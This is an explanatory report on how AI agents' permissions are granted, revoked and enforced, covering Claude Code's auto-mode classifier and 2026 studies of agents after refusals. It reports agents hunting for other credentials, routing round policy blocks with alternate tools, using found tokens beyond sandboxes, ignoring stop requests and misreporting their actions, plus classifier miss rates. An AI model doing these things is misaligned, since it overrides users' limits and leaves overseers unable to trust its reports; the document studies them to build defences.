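The second agent may also be working for Maria's colleague Amir. Shutting it down would interrupt a job that Amir still permits, but if it continues unchanged, it could keep using Maria's permission. In Zhu and Wang's design, it can continue only after explicitly switching to Amir's permission, and only if that permission alone covers the remaining work.

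They tested the design in 17 cases on one computer. An action that the program had already scheduled still went through in both trials where the program only cancelled the work, and in the single trial with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action in two out of two trials, and again after a restart. A separate checking program accepted all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records. The tests involved no real bank, queue or login service, so they show that the logic works but not that companies could easily deploy it. Every service that might act on Maria's permission would have to support the fence. Quiescence also doesn't reverse anything, so she would still have to correct the payments made at the wrong rate.

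### Telling other services that access has ended

A service that checks a signed token without contacting the issuer may keep accepting it until it expires. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives services a standard way to send one another signed messages about security events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of those events, such as a session ending or a password changing. When Maria disconnects the agent, her company's login service can send a "session revoked" event to the accounting service and the bank, which can then reject the token immediately.

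South sees these standards as the way to spread a revocation almost immediately, and reports that another OpenID group is including reliable session termination in its requirements for companies. But each service has to subscribe to the events, match them to the right tokens and decide how to respond. The event must also identify the agent's session, or the bank might log Maria out too. A message that access has ended does not cancel the queued reminders. A company could use the message to trigger Zhu and Wang's fences, but would still need their accounting stage to find out what was left.

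South considers revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer, such as macaroons. To limit the damage from a late revocation, South suggests giving a credential a fixed number of uses as well as an expiry time. An agent can make thousands of calls in five minutes, so a short expiry time alone may not protect much. A limit of 50 payments bounds the loss however quickly the agent works, provided somebody counts them.

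### How long should credentials last?

Short token lifetimes help most against theft. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who copies a travel agent's token over public Wi-Fi and changes the customer's flight days later. The risk is greater when agents pause and resume unpredictably, because developers may be tempted to issue tokens that last through any pause. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant access to end. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers paid more attention to how agents accumulate information than to how agents give it up.

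Maria wouldn't notice shorter access tokens if the host renewed them properly. With five-minute tokens, the host would renew 71 times in six hours instead of 5 times, which would put more load on the authorization server and create more chances for two workers to collide. Shorter tokens also add little protection if a thief can copy the refresh token from the same folder, which is another reason to keep the refresh token in a vault.

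A short-lived authorisation behind the refresh token inconveniences the user. If Maria had to log in every hour, she might choose the broadest and longest permission on offer to stop the prompts, and the short expiry meant to limit the agent would have given it more power. Anthropic has measured how readily people approve such prompts in Claude Code.

OpenAI's guide for Codex suggests a weekly job that asks Codex to reply "OK", so that the login does not expire when there is no real work. The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but this job keeps a login active even if nobody needs it. OpenAI prefers API keys for most automation. These avoid the refresh race but have the usual weaknesses of long-lived keys.

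For Maria's job, the best arrangement is probably an access token that lasts an hour or less and is renewed by a vault, along with an authorisation that covers this task and ends that evening. The $500 payment needs a separate approval, which the bank checks when it pays. Maria would log in once in the morning and approve one payment. She would need to log in again only if something like the password change happened.

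## Claude Code: approval prompts and what a blocked agent is told

Maria's invoice job needs her approval once in six hours. Programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, because its manual mode prompts them before most commands and file changes. By late 2026, a second model was making most of these decisions by judging whether the user had authorised each action.

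### Prompts and saved rules

When an agent in manual mode tries to run a project's tests, the user sees the command `npm test`, a short description and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The main choices are "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" and "No". According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, a user who answers no can add a comment, such as "use the staging database". Claude receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. If the user gives no reason, Claude Code normally ends the agent's turn so that the agent doesn't have to guess what was wrong.

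"Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project, but permission to edit files ends with the session. Users can also write their own rules to allow an action, forbid it or make Claude Code ask every time. As in Cedar, ordinary code enforces the rules, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. A rule that makes Claude Code ask also overrides one that allows the action. Rules for shell commands match the text of a command, not its effect, and Anthropic warns that they are not a security boundary.

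Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier engineering article from Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), gave a figure of 93%. Most commands are routine, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, though some of those users may only want changes.

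The saved rules are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. In June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

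### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the alternative as a trial for customers on its Team plan. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, lists it as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Claude Code decides what to do with an action in this order:

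1. It applies the user's own rules. Auto mode suspends permissions that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. It allows actions that only read data, and edits to files in the working folder. Some files are exceptions, such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. It sends almost everything else to the second model, called the classifier. This includes most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason.

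Anthropic's configuration guide sets out the classifier's own order of precedence. The classifier blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user says. It blocks other destructive actions unless they match a listed exception or the user has specifically asked for them. For example, a user who writes "force-push this branch" has authorised a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but a user who writes "clean up the repo" has not.

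The user's request sets the limits of what is authorised. Anything the agent chooses for itself is "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". Approval given in conversation must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, and it normally covers only one action.

Users can set limits in the same way. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, and Claude cannot decide for itself that the ban no longer applies. But the ban exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may remove the message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

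The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval, and the results of tool calls because they may contain injected instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, where an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user would approve. But without this information, if an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

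### The agent that searched for other tokens

The March article includes examples adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. It began searching systematically through environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens without asking for permission, as PocketOS's agent did before it deleted the database. Anthropic does not say which service rejected the agent or whether the agent found a token.

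Anthropic classes this search for credentials as overeager behaviour and says auto mode would block it, because the tokens might be meant for a different task. The user had asked for the task but had not mentioned finding new credentials, so the agent chose to search on its own. Such a search can be hard to detect because the agent has no hostile purpose and the search looks like ordinary problem-solving.

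Claude Code cannot ban all use of credentials, because programs need them to run. By default, Claude may read a project's `.env` file, where developers often keep keys, and send a key to the service it belongs to. The classifier can check where a key is going but not why somebody created it, so what the agent does with the key needs a separate check. One default rule blocks Claude from deleting a stored resource that it did not create in that session, unless the user has named the resource.

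In another logged case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. Auto mode should block this too, because the job might belong to somebody else.

### What the agent is told after a block

Claude receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. In the March design, the refusal comes with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer way to do the task, not trying to get round the block. Claude then carries on working, because otherwise one mistaken block could end a job that had been running for hours.

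Anthropic gives an example from its own staff in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The upload may have failed because of a simple fault, but Claude's workaround would have let anyone read the report.

In most sessions, the only reason Claude now receives is the name of the rule, such as `[Data Exfiltration]`. From this the agent can tell that its action was refused, and roughly why, but not which part of the action to change. A fuller explanation might help, as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

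*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a similar example. A user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, but the tool also overwrote some source code. Auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested. The study's own approval system, which gathers evidence of a command's effects in a sandbox, blocked it and explained the problem. The agent then copied the files itself without damaging the code. This single case doesn't show how often explanations work.

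If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and tell Claude that it may retry one.

In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, since there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working, but the blocked action does not run. An overnight job can therefore continue after three mistaken blocks. However, Anthropic had described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, and unattended runs no longer have that backstop. Each new attempt still has to pass the classifier, which sometimes makes mistakes.

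Claude Code also distinguishes refusals by the classifier from faults in it. If the classifier times out or gives an unreadable answer, Claude Code blocks the action to be safe. The user then sees a message such as "Auto mode could not evaluate this action" rather than one saying that the classifier denied it. Adding a permission would not help, because no rule caused the block.

### Anthropic's tests

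For the March article, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overeager actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

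Anthropic could have reduced the number of misses by accepting more interruptions. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reviews whatever it flagged more carefully. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which did not give it permission to force-push.

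The August study compared the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

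The study is good evidence that people stop reading prompts when they get many of them. It is weaker evidence of how an engineer would treat a command aimed at the company's live database. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not that the prompts were the test. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action usually looks like part of the task. Anthropic reports no rate of mistaken blocks from this study, so it covers only one side of the tradeoff between stopping dangerous commands and allowing safe ones.

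Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, and some return to manual review for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does this when working on live infrastructure. The higher rate in manual sessions may therefore be partly due to riskier work.

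An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code against prompt injection for Anthropic. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it sells the product. It has still published unfavourable results, including auto mode's 17% miss rate, and it says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of important systems.

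### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". For each request, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change, and the test environment contained similar items that it had to leave alone.

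The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 affected a forbidden item. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 forbidden actions (81%) and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8% of its tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from counting actions that the classifier never reviewed. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and the agent often changed the jobs and files by editing those records. Auto mode allows edits in that folder without classifier review because programmers can normally review and reverse them. Such edits made up 51 of the 115 missed actions. Ji and colleagues include them because they harm the user whether or not the classifier reviews them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions it did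 review, or 70%.

The rest of the gap has more to do with the kind of action tested. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions from months of ordinary work that somebody had recognised as going too far. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden items side by side to find out where the classifier fails. They say their rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's and doesn't predict how auto mode performs in everyday use.

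A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depended on what the requests left out. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), while Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. These figures leave out actions that never reached the classifier, so the comparable April figure is 70%. The lower rate doesn't prove that the classifier improved, because there were only 24 actions and a different model was running the agent.

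Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier tool calls. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

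| Test | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
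| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same 24 | 8% | 2% |

The classifier's decisions vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the original requests, the classifier missed 67% of the 24 actions. Stating the limits reduced that to 8%.

The missing limits explain only some of the classifier's misses. Under Anthropic's principle, a user who hasn't mentioned a colleague's files hasn't authorised anyone to delete them, so missing those deletions was a failure to apply the principle. But a request to delete the old files for a range of tickets could reasonably mean all of them, and the classifier had no information about the limits those deletions broke.

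A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but this apparent improvement came from a fault. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no answer. Mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

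Stating the limits in the request helped the agent even more than the classifier did. When Claude Code repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, it attempted no forbidden actions, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete, while real users will forget some. They suggest that systems should ask the user when the limits are unclear, but auto mode currently nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

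## Experiments on what agents do after a refusal

The tests of Claude Code's classifier measure how often it stops a forbidden action, not what the agent does next. After a block, the agent at PocketOS searched for another token. Several groups ran experiments in 2026 on how agents respond to a block. They varied the reason for the failure, the information the agent received and the other tools or credentials it could use.

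### The same failure as a refusal and as a fault

Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, built 43 scenarios in which an agent's first tool call fails and a second tool could produce the same result. The tasks involve files, email, payments, cloud access, code, and customer and staff records. Within each scenario, the request and the tools stayed the same but the error message varied. It attributed the failure to a host policy forbidding the action, attributed it to a technical fault, or gave no reason.

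Using the second tool was right after a fault but wrong after a refusal, because the rule forbade the result, whichever tool produced it.

Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot worked through the scenarios in 23,056 runs. A script judged each run by the agent's tool calls, not by the agent's own account of its work. For the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests, the table shows how often each model used the second tool when no message pointed to it. Each figure is based on about 175 runs.

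| Model | After a refusal | After a fault | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 15% | 65% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 53% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 50% | 49% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 27% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 21% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 38% | 38% |

Every model carried on less often after a refusal (3% to 30% of runs) than after a fault (17% to 67%), so the stated reason affected what they did. But a low rate after a refusal doesn't always indicate good judgement. GPT-5.4-nano got round only 3% of refusals, but it also gave up after most faults, when it should have continued.

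The models treated an unexplained failure much like a fault. The two rates were within nine points of each other for every model. Agents therefore seem to carry on unless they get a clear refusal, which some services, such as Railway's API, don't give.

Recovery advice attached to a refusal undid much of this restraint in seven of the nine models.

All nine models were low-cost, and three ran with reasoning turned off, so larger models may behave differently. The tools were simulated, and each scenario had only one alternative. The refusals also included a plain statement that they came from the host's policy, which many real refusals lack.

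### Removing the advice and remembering the refusal

A host can correct much of this without changing the model, because it records whether it refused a call or the call failed because of a fault. Lian and colleagues tested several remedies on four of the models in 11,352 further runs. The simplest was to remove recovery advice from refusal messages and leave it in fault messages.

They also gave the host a memory of refused effects. When the host refuses a call, it records what the call would have brought about, such as a customer list reaching an outside company. It then applies the refusal to every tool for the rest of the session:

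```
after a refusal:     add the call's effect to the refused list
before a later call: if its effect is on the list,
                     refuse it and repeat the original message
after a fault:       add nothing
```

The next table gives the results when the failure message originally contained advice. The middle column covers 24 high-risk scenarios, such as exposing customer data, turning off a security control or paying a large bill without the required approval.

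| Remedy | High-risk refusals the agents got round | Faults they recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Advice removed from every failure | 18% | 34% |
| Advice removed from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| Memory of refused effects only | 0% | 81% |
| Advice removed from refusals, plus memory | 0% | 82% |
| Rule in the system prompt against getting round refusals | 39% | 71% |
| Structured label marking the refusal | 44% | 77% |
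| Second model reviewing each later call | 7% | 9% |

Removing the advice from refusals lowered the rate to 18%, about the same as when the agents had received no advice at all. The memory stopped the remaining cases, but that 0% follows from its design, since the host refuses every call that would have the recorded effect. The experiment is more informative about the memory's side effects. The memory blocked nothing in 516 runs with a fault, and the recovery rate was 82%, compared with 83% before.

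Combining the two remedies helps more than the table shows. With the memory alone, the host refused a later call in 61% of the runs that began with a refusal. Removing the advice as well reduced this to 15%. In a real system, the memory might fail to recognise some effects, so fewer attempts would mean fewer chances for a forbidden call to succeed.

The reviewing model, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to allow a change of tool after a fault, but it blocked 88% of the calls it reviewed after faults, close to the 90% it blocked after refusals. It had to infer the reason for the failure from the same text the agent received, whereas the host already had that information.

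The memory depends on the host recognising an effect. In the tests, a script written for each scenario did this. A company would need rules about effects, which are harder to write than rules about tools. The memory also records nothing until a rule has refused something. Lian and colleagues ran a separate test with OpenAI's kit for building agents and the official MCP file server. The policy was meant to keep customer data out of a shared folder, but its rule covered only one of the tools that could put a file there. In 21 of 40 runs, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-6 Luna put a file of customer data there without triggering a refusal. When the rule covered every tool that could write to the folder, no file got there in 60 runs.

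### What a refusal message should contain

Lian and colleagues conclude that a refusal should contain no recovery advice and should block the refused effect for the rest of the session. Existing products often give such advice. Progent's default message suggests trying other tools, and Claude Code originally asked a blocked agent for a safer way to do the task. In public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, at least 62 of 403 different refusal messages pointed to another way to continue. Most of this advice is harmless, such as a suggestion to edit a template instead of a secrets file.

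Xu and colleagues found that agents finished more tasks safely when a refusal came with an explanation and help to replan. The recommendation still allows the explanation, because a message can give the reason for a refusal without suggesting how to continue. Advice is also less dangerous when ordinary code checks the next attempt, as the memory does. A host without such a check should probably give the reason and leave out the advice.

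A refusal might read: "Company policy does not allow customer data to leave the company. This applies to every tool. Tell the user, who can ask the data protection team for an exception." From this, the agent can learn what the rule covers and how to resume the work legitimately. Nobody has tested this exact wording, and better wording does not prevent every workaround. The four models still got round 44% of the high-risk refusals when the structured label in the table marked them as covering any tool for the rest of the session.

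The host should also tell the user about the refusal directly. In the test with real software, GPT-4o-mini stopped in all ten runs with a plain refusal and explained that policy forbade the transfer. In nine of the ten runs with advice, it got round the refusal, reported success and didn't mention the policy. GPT-6 Luna once reported failure after it had already put a copy in the folder. A user who saw only that message would think nobody outside the company could get the file.

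### A blocked route and a token left in the project

Finished products with stronger models did better in a small test of clear refusals. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, examined whether a rules file, a page of instructions that a team leaves in a project for coding agents, works as a security control. The boundary tests used Claude Code with Opus 5.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and a coding agent called OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each agent worked on five small projects per test under each of three conditions, or arms:

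- **No file:** the project contained no instructions.
- **Rules file:** the project contained about 300 words of coding and security rules, including one about the boundary in that test.
- **Neutral file:** the project contained a file of similar length with no rule that anyone could check.

In one test, a service refused the agent's request with a 403 (forbidden). The documentation described an older route that would finish the job, but marked it "do not use". A gate, an ordinary program between the agent and the service, blocked and logged any request to that route. Dhuri had planned to run the first two arms both with and without the gate, but a script error meant they ran only with it. The neutral-file arm ran only without it. The study therefore can't show whether the rules file alone would have kept agents off the old route.

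With the gate, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in all 30 runs. In one of them, it first tried the old route, which the gate blocked. Without the gate, the agent stopped in 14 of 15 runs. In the remaining run, OpenCode sent one request by the old route and described it as a check, and the service accepted the request.

Another test closely resembled the PocketOS incident. The agent's token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment. A file the agent didn't need for the task contained a token with much broader permissions, and the documentation described a destructive administrator command.

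| Arm | Gate | Runs in which the found token reached the service |
|---|---|---|
| No file | Yes | 5 of 15 |
| Rules file | Yes | 0 of 15 |
| Neutral file | No | 4 of 15 |

OpenCode was the only agent that used the token. It did so nine times, and in three of those cases its final message didn't mention the token. No run destroyed any data. In two runs, Claude Code reported that it had found the token but not used it. Across the three arms, the agents asked a person for a decision before the destructive step in 28 of 45 runs.

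The gate checked where a request was going, not which token it carried, so it didn't prevent the five uses in the no-file arm. Stopping them would have required the service to reject the token for that job or the team to keep the token out of the project.

The rules file may have helped, since it told agents never to use a credential they had not received for the task. A token that OpenCode had found reached the service in all five runs without a file and in none of the five with the rules. In one of the runs with the rules, OpenCode still tried to use an administrator token from a backup file on the destructive route, but the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to establish that the rule made the difference. In a separate set of coding tasks, the file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99% to 68%, because Codex applied one of the rules more strictly than Dhuri had intended.

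The study has other limits. The projects were tiny, one person judged all the agents' messages, and the products' own permission prompts were off. Each test had only 15 runs per arm, so Dhuri drew no statistical conclusion about any boundary.

### Using things from outside a sandbox

Anthropic has tested its own models on a much larger set of similar scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone.

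The figures probably come from Siren, a test that *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described later that month. Siren gives a model a routine task in an insecure sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. It includes 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search, but they never permit it to leave the sandbox.

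Siren records whether a model reaches outside its sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable grounds to think it has permission. Anthropic calls this last behaviour misaligned. Its rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. But those newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

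Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and used Claude Code's auto mode to check their actions. With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

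Siren's scenarios are meant to be tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's products, so the rates don't predict how often this happens in ordinary work. Anthropic has not established why the newer models improved. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

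### Persistence when nobody explains the block

Agents in Siren stopped more often when they had a description of their limits. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents without one. It tested 12 combinations of a model and a coding agent on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the operating system limited which websites the agent could reach, made most of the disk read-only and withheld administrator powers. The agents encountered these limits only as ordinary errors, such as an unexplained 403 from a blocked website.

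They very rarely gave up. The table covers the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest policy:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Under the strictest policy, runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked requests, while runs that lacked the necessary administrator powers averaged 1.4 blocked attempts. The repeated network requests fit Lian and colleagues' finding that models treat an unexplained failure as a fault.

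Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each with and without the strict policy, using Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna. The strict policy roughly tripled the median cost per run on both tasks. Almost all of the increase came from building workarounds, such as compiling software from source code when the agent could not download it.

These workarounds were not necessarily misconduct. The policy blocked certain websites but did not forbid the software they offered, and an agent could often get the same packages from a permitted site. In Lian and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, the rule forbade the result itself, so every workaround broke it. An agent that receives only a 403 can't tell which kind of rule blocked it. A good refusal message would therefore state whether the rule forbids the result or only one way of reaching it. If it forbids only one way, the message can safely name a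 permitted alternative.

The study used a single benchmark, with three runs of each task for every combination and policy. The strictest level changed several restrictions at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Davidovich and colleagues measured how the restrictions affected time, money and success, but did not test how well those restrictions protect a system.

### A server that asks agents to leave

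A service can also ask an agent to leave without blocking it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposed the Recuse Signal, a standard notice that a server shows when a program connects. The notice asks automated agents to disconnect and tell their operator. The agent's credentials still work, so compliance is voluntary, as it is with `robots.txt`, the file in which a website asks search engines not to visit certain pages.

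The test task was to log in to a server and check its free disk space. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. Together, the four models withdrew in 82.5% of runs. Munirathinam left a fifth model, Llama 3.3, out of that figure because it mostly failed to connect and produced garbled output. Without the notice, the five models completed the task in 98 of 100 runs.

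In a smaller test, the prompt included a statement that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew in all five and Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs. Both responses are defensible, because an owner should be able to make an exception, but the agent's only evidence was a sentence in its prompt that an attacker could also have written. The safest course is to report the conflict and wait for the owner to confirm the exception through the server itself.

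When the server only issued a warning, agents were free to continue and did so. In 100 runs, none of them passed the warning on to the operator. A service that needs a person to see a message should send it to that person directly.

Stopping an agent partway through a job was harder. Munirathinam had agents run a four-part health check on a server and asked them to stop after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the request. When the request appeared in a command's output, the models never mentioned it in their final messages. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they always mentioned it, but only after finishing the job. In a later test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

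Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop into an ordinary program, which scanned every tool result for the halt signal and ended the agent's run as soon as it appeared. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the same models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. It caused no false stops in 60 runs without a signal. As with the memory of refused effects, the perfect score follows from the design. The program also works only if the agent's operator has installed it, so a service can't rely on it to stop somebody else's agent.

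These were small tests with older models and harmless, read-only tasks. An agent that runs two more commands may be finishing a report rather than ignoring the request to stop, though the signal's rules count both as failures to stop. The results still give Maria a reason not to rely on a message to stop her invoice agent, since the host can end the run and the authorization server can revoke the agent's token.

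### Benchmarks that reward any way round an error

Training may be one source of this persistence. Developers want agents that cope with broken tools, and they measure this with benchmarks that inject failures into a task. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine kinds of failure, including timeouts, overloaded servers and authentication errors. In some tasks the agent can succeed by retrying, in others it has to switch to an equivalent tool, and in a third group every route is blocked and the agent should stop and ask for help.

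Only the tasks that an agent can complete count towards the published scores. The impossible ones appear in training, where the reward works roughly like this:

```
task completed:      1.0 × efficiency × penalty for repetition
task not completed:  0.3 × (required actions done / all required actions)
                         × penalty for repetition
```

Suppose a task has four required actions, and an authentication error appears after the second. An agent that stops and reports the error receives a reward of 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.15, while one that switches to another tool and finishes quickly receives 1.0. These rewards train agents to switch tools after an authentication error, which is appropriate if the credential has expired and the user permits the other tool. But if somebody has withdrawn the agent's access, the same rewards would train it to get around a refusal.

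Chen and colleagues meant the errors to represent faults and the alternative tools to be legitimate substitutes. They also had a reason not to reward stopping, since an agent might learn to collect the reward by giving up early. During training, the model received written guidance about when to ask for help. But it also became better at completing tasks after failures, and its additional gain from training was larger for authentication and format errors than for several other kinds. None of the nine failures was an explicit policy refusal, so the study doesn't show whether the model would also keep pursuing the task after a refusal. Lian and colleagues warn that such benchmarks reward the behaviour that their own study counted as a bypass.

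Adding security rules to an ordinary benchmark can introduce the same flaw. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, seven Terminal-Bench tasks had no permitted solution. An agent that recognised this after a minute and explained the problem would fail, just like one that spent its whole time limit looking for a solution.

A better benchmark would present the same failure once as a fault and once as a refusal, and give credit for continuing after the fault and stopping after the refusal. Lian and colleagues calculate the difference:

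```
discrimination = share of runs that continue after a fault
               − share of runs that continue after a refusal
```

An agent that always continues scores zero, and so does one that always stops. GPT-5-nano had the highest score without advice, at 65 − 15 = 50 points. An agent that recovers from 60% of faults and gets round 10% of refusals would also score 50, so the score alone can hide a weakness. Developers therefore need to report both rates, and to decide separately how many bypassed refusals they can accept when the action is a large payment or the deletion of a database.
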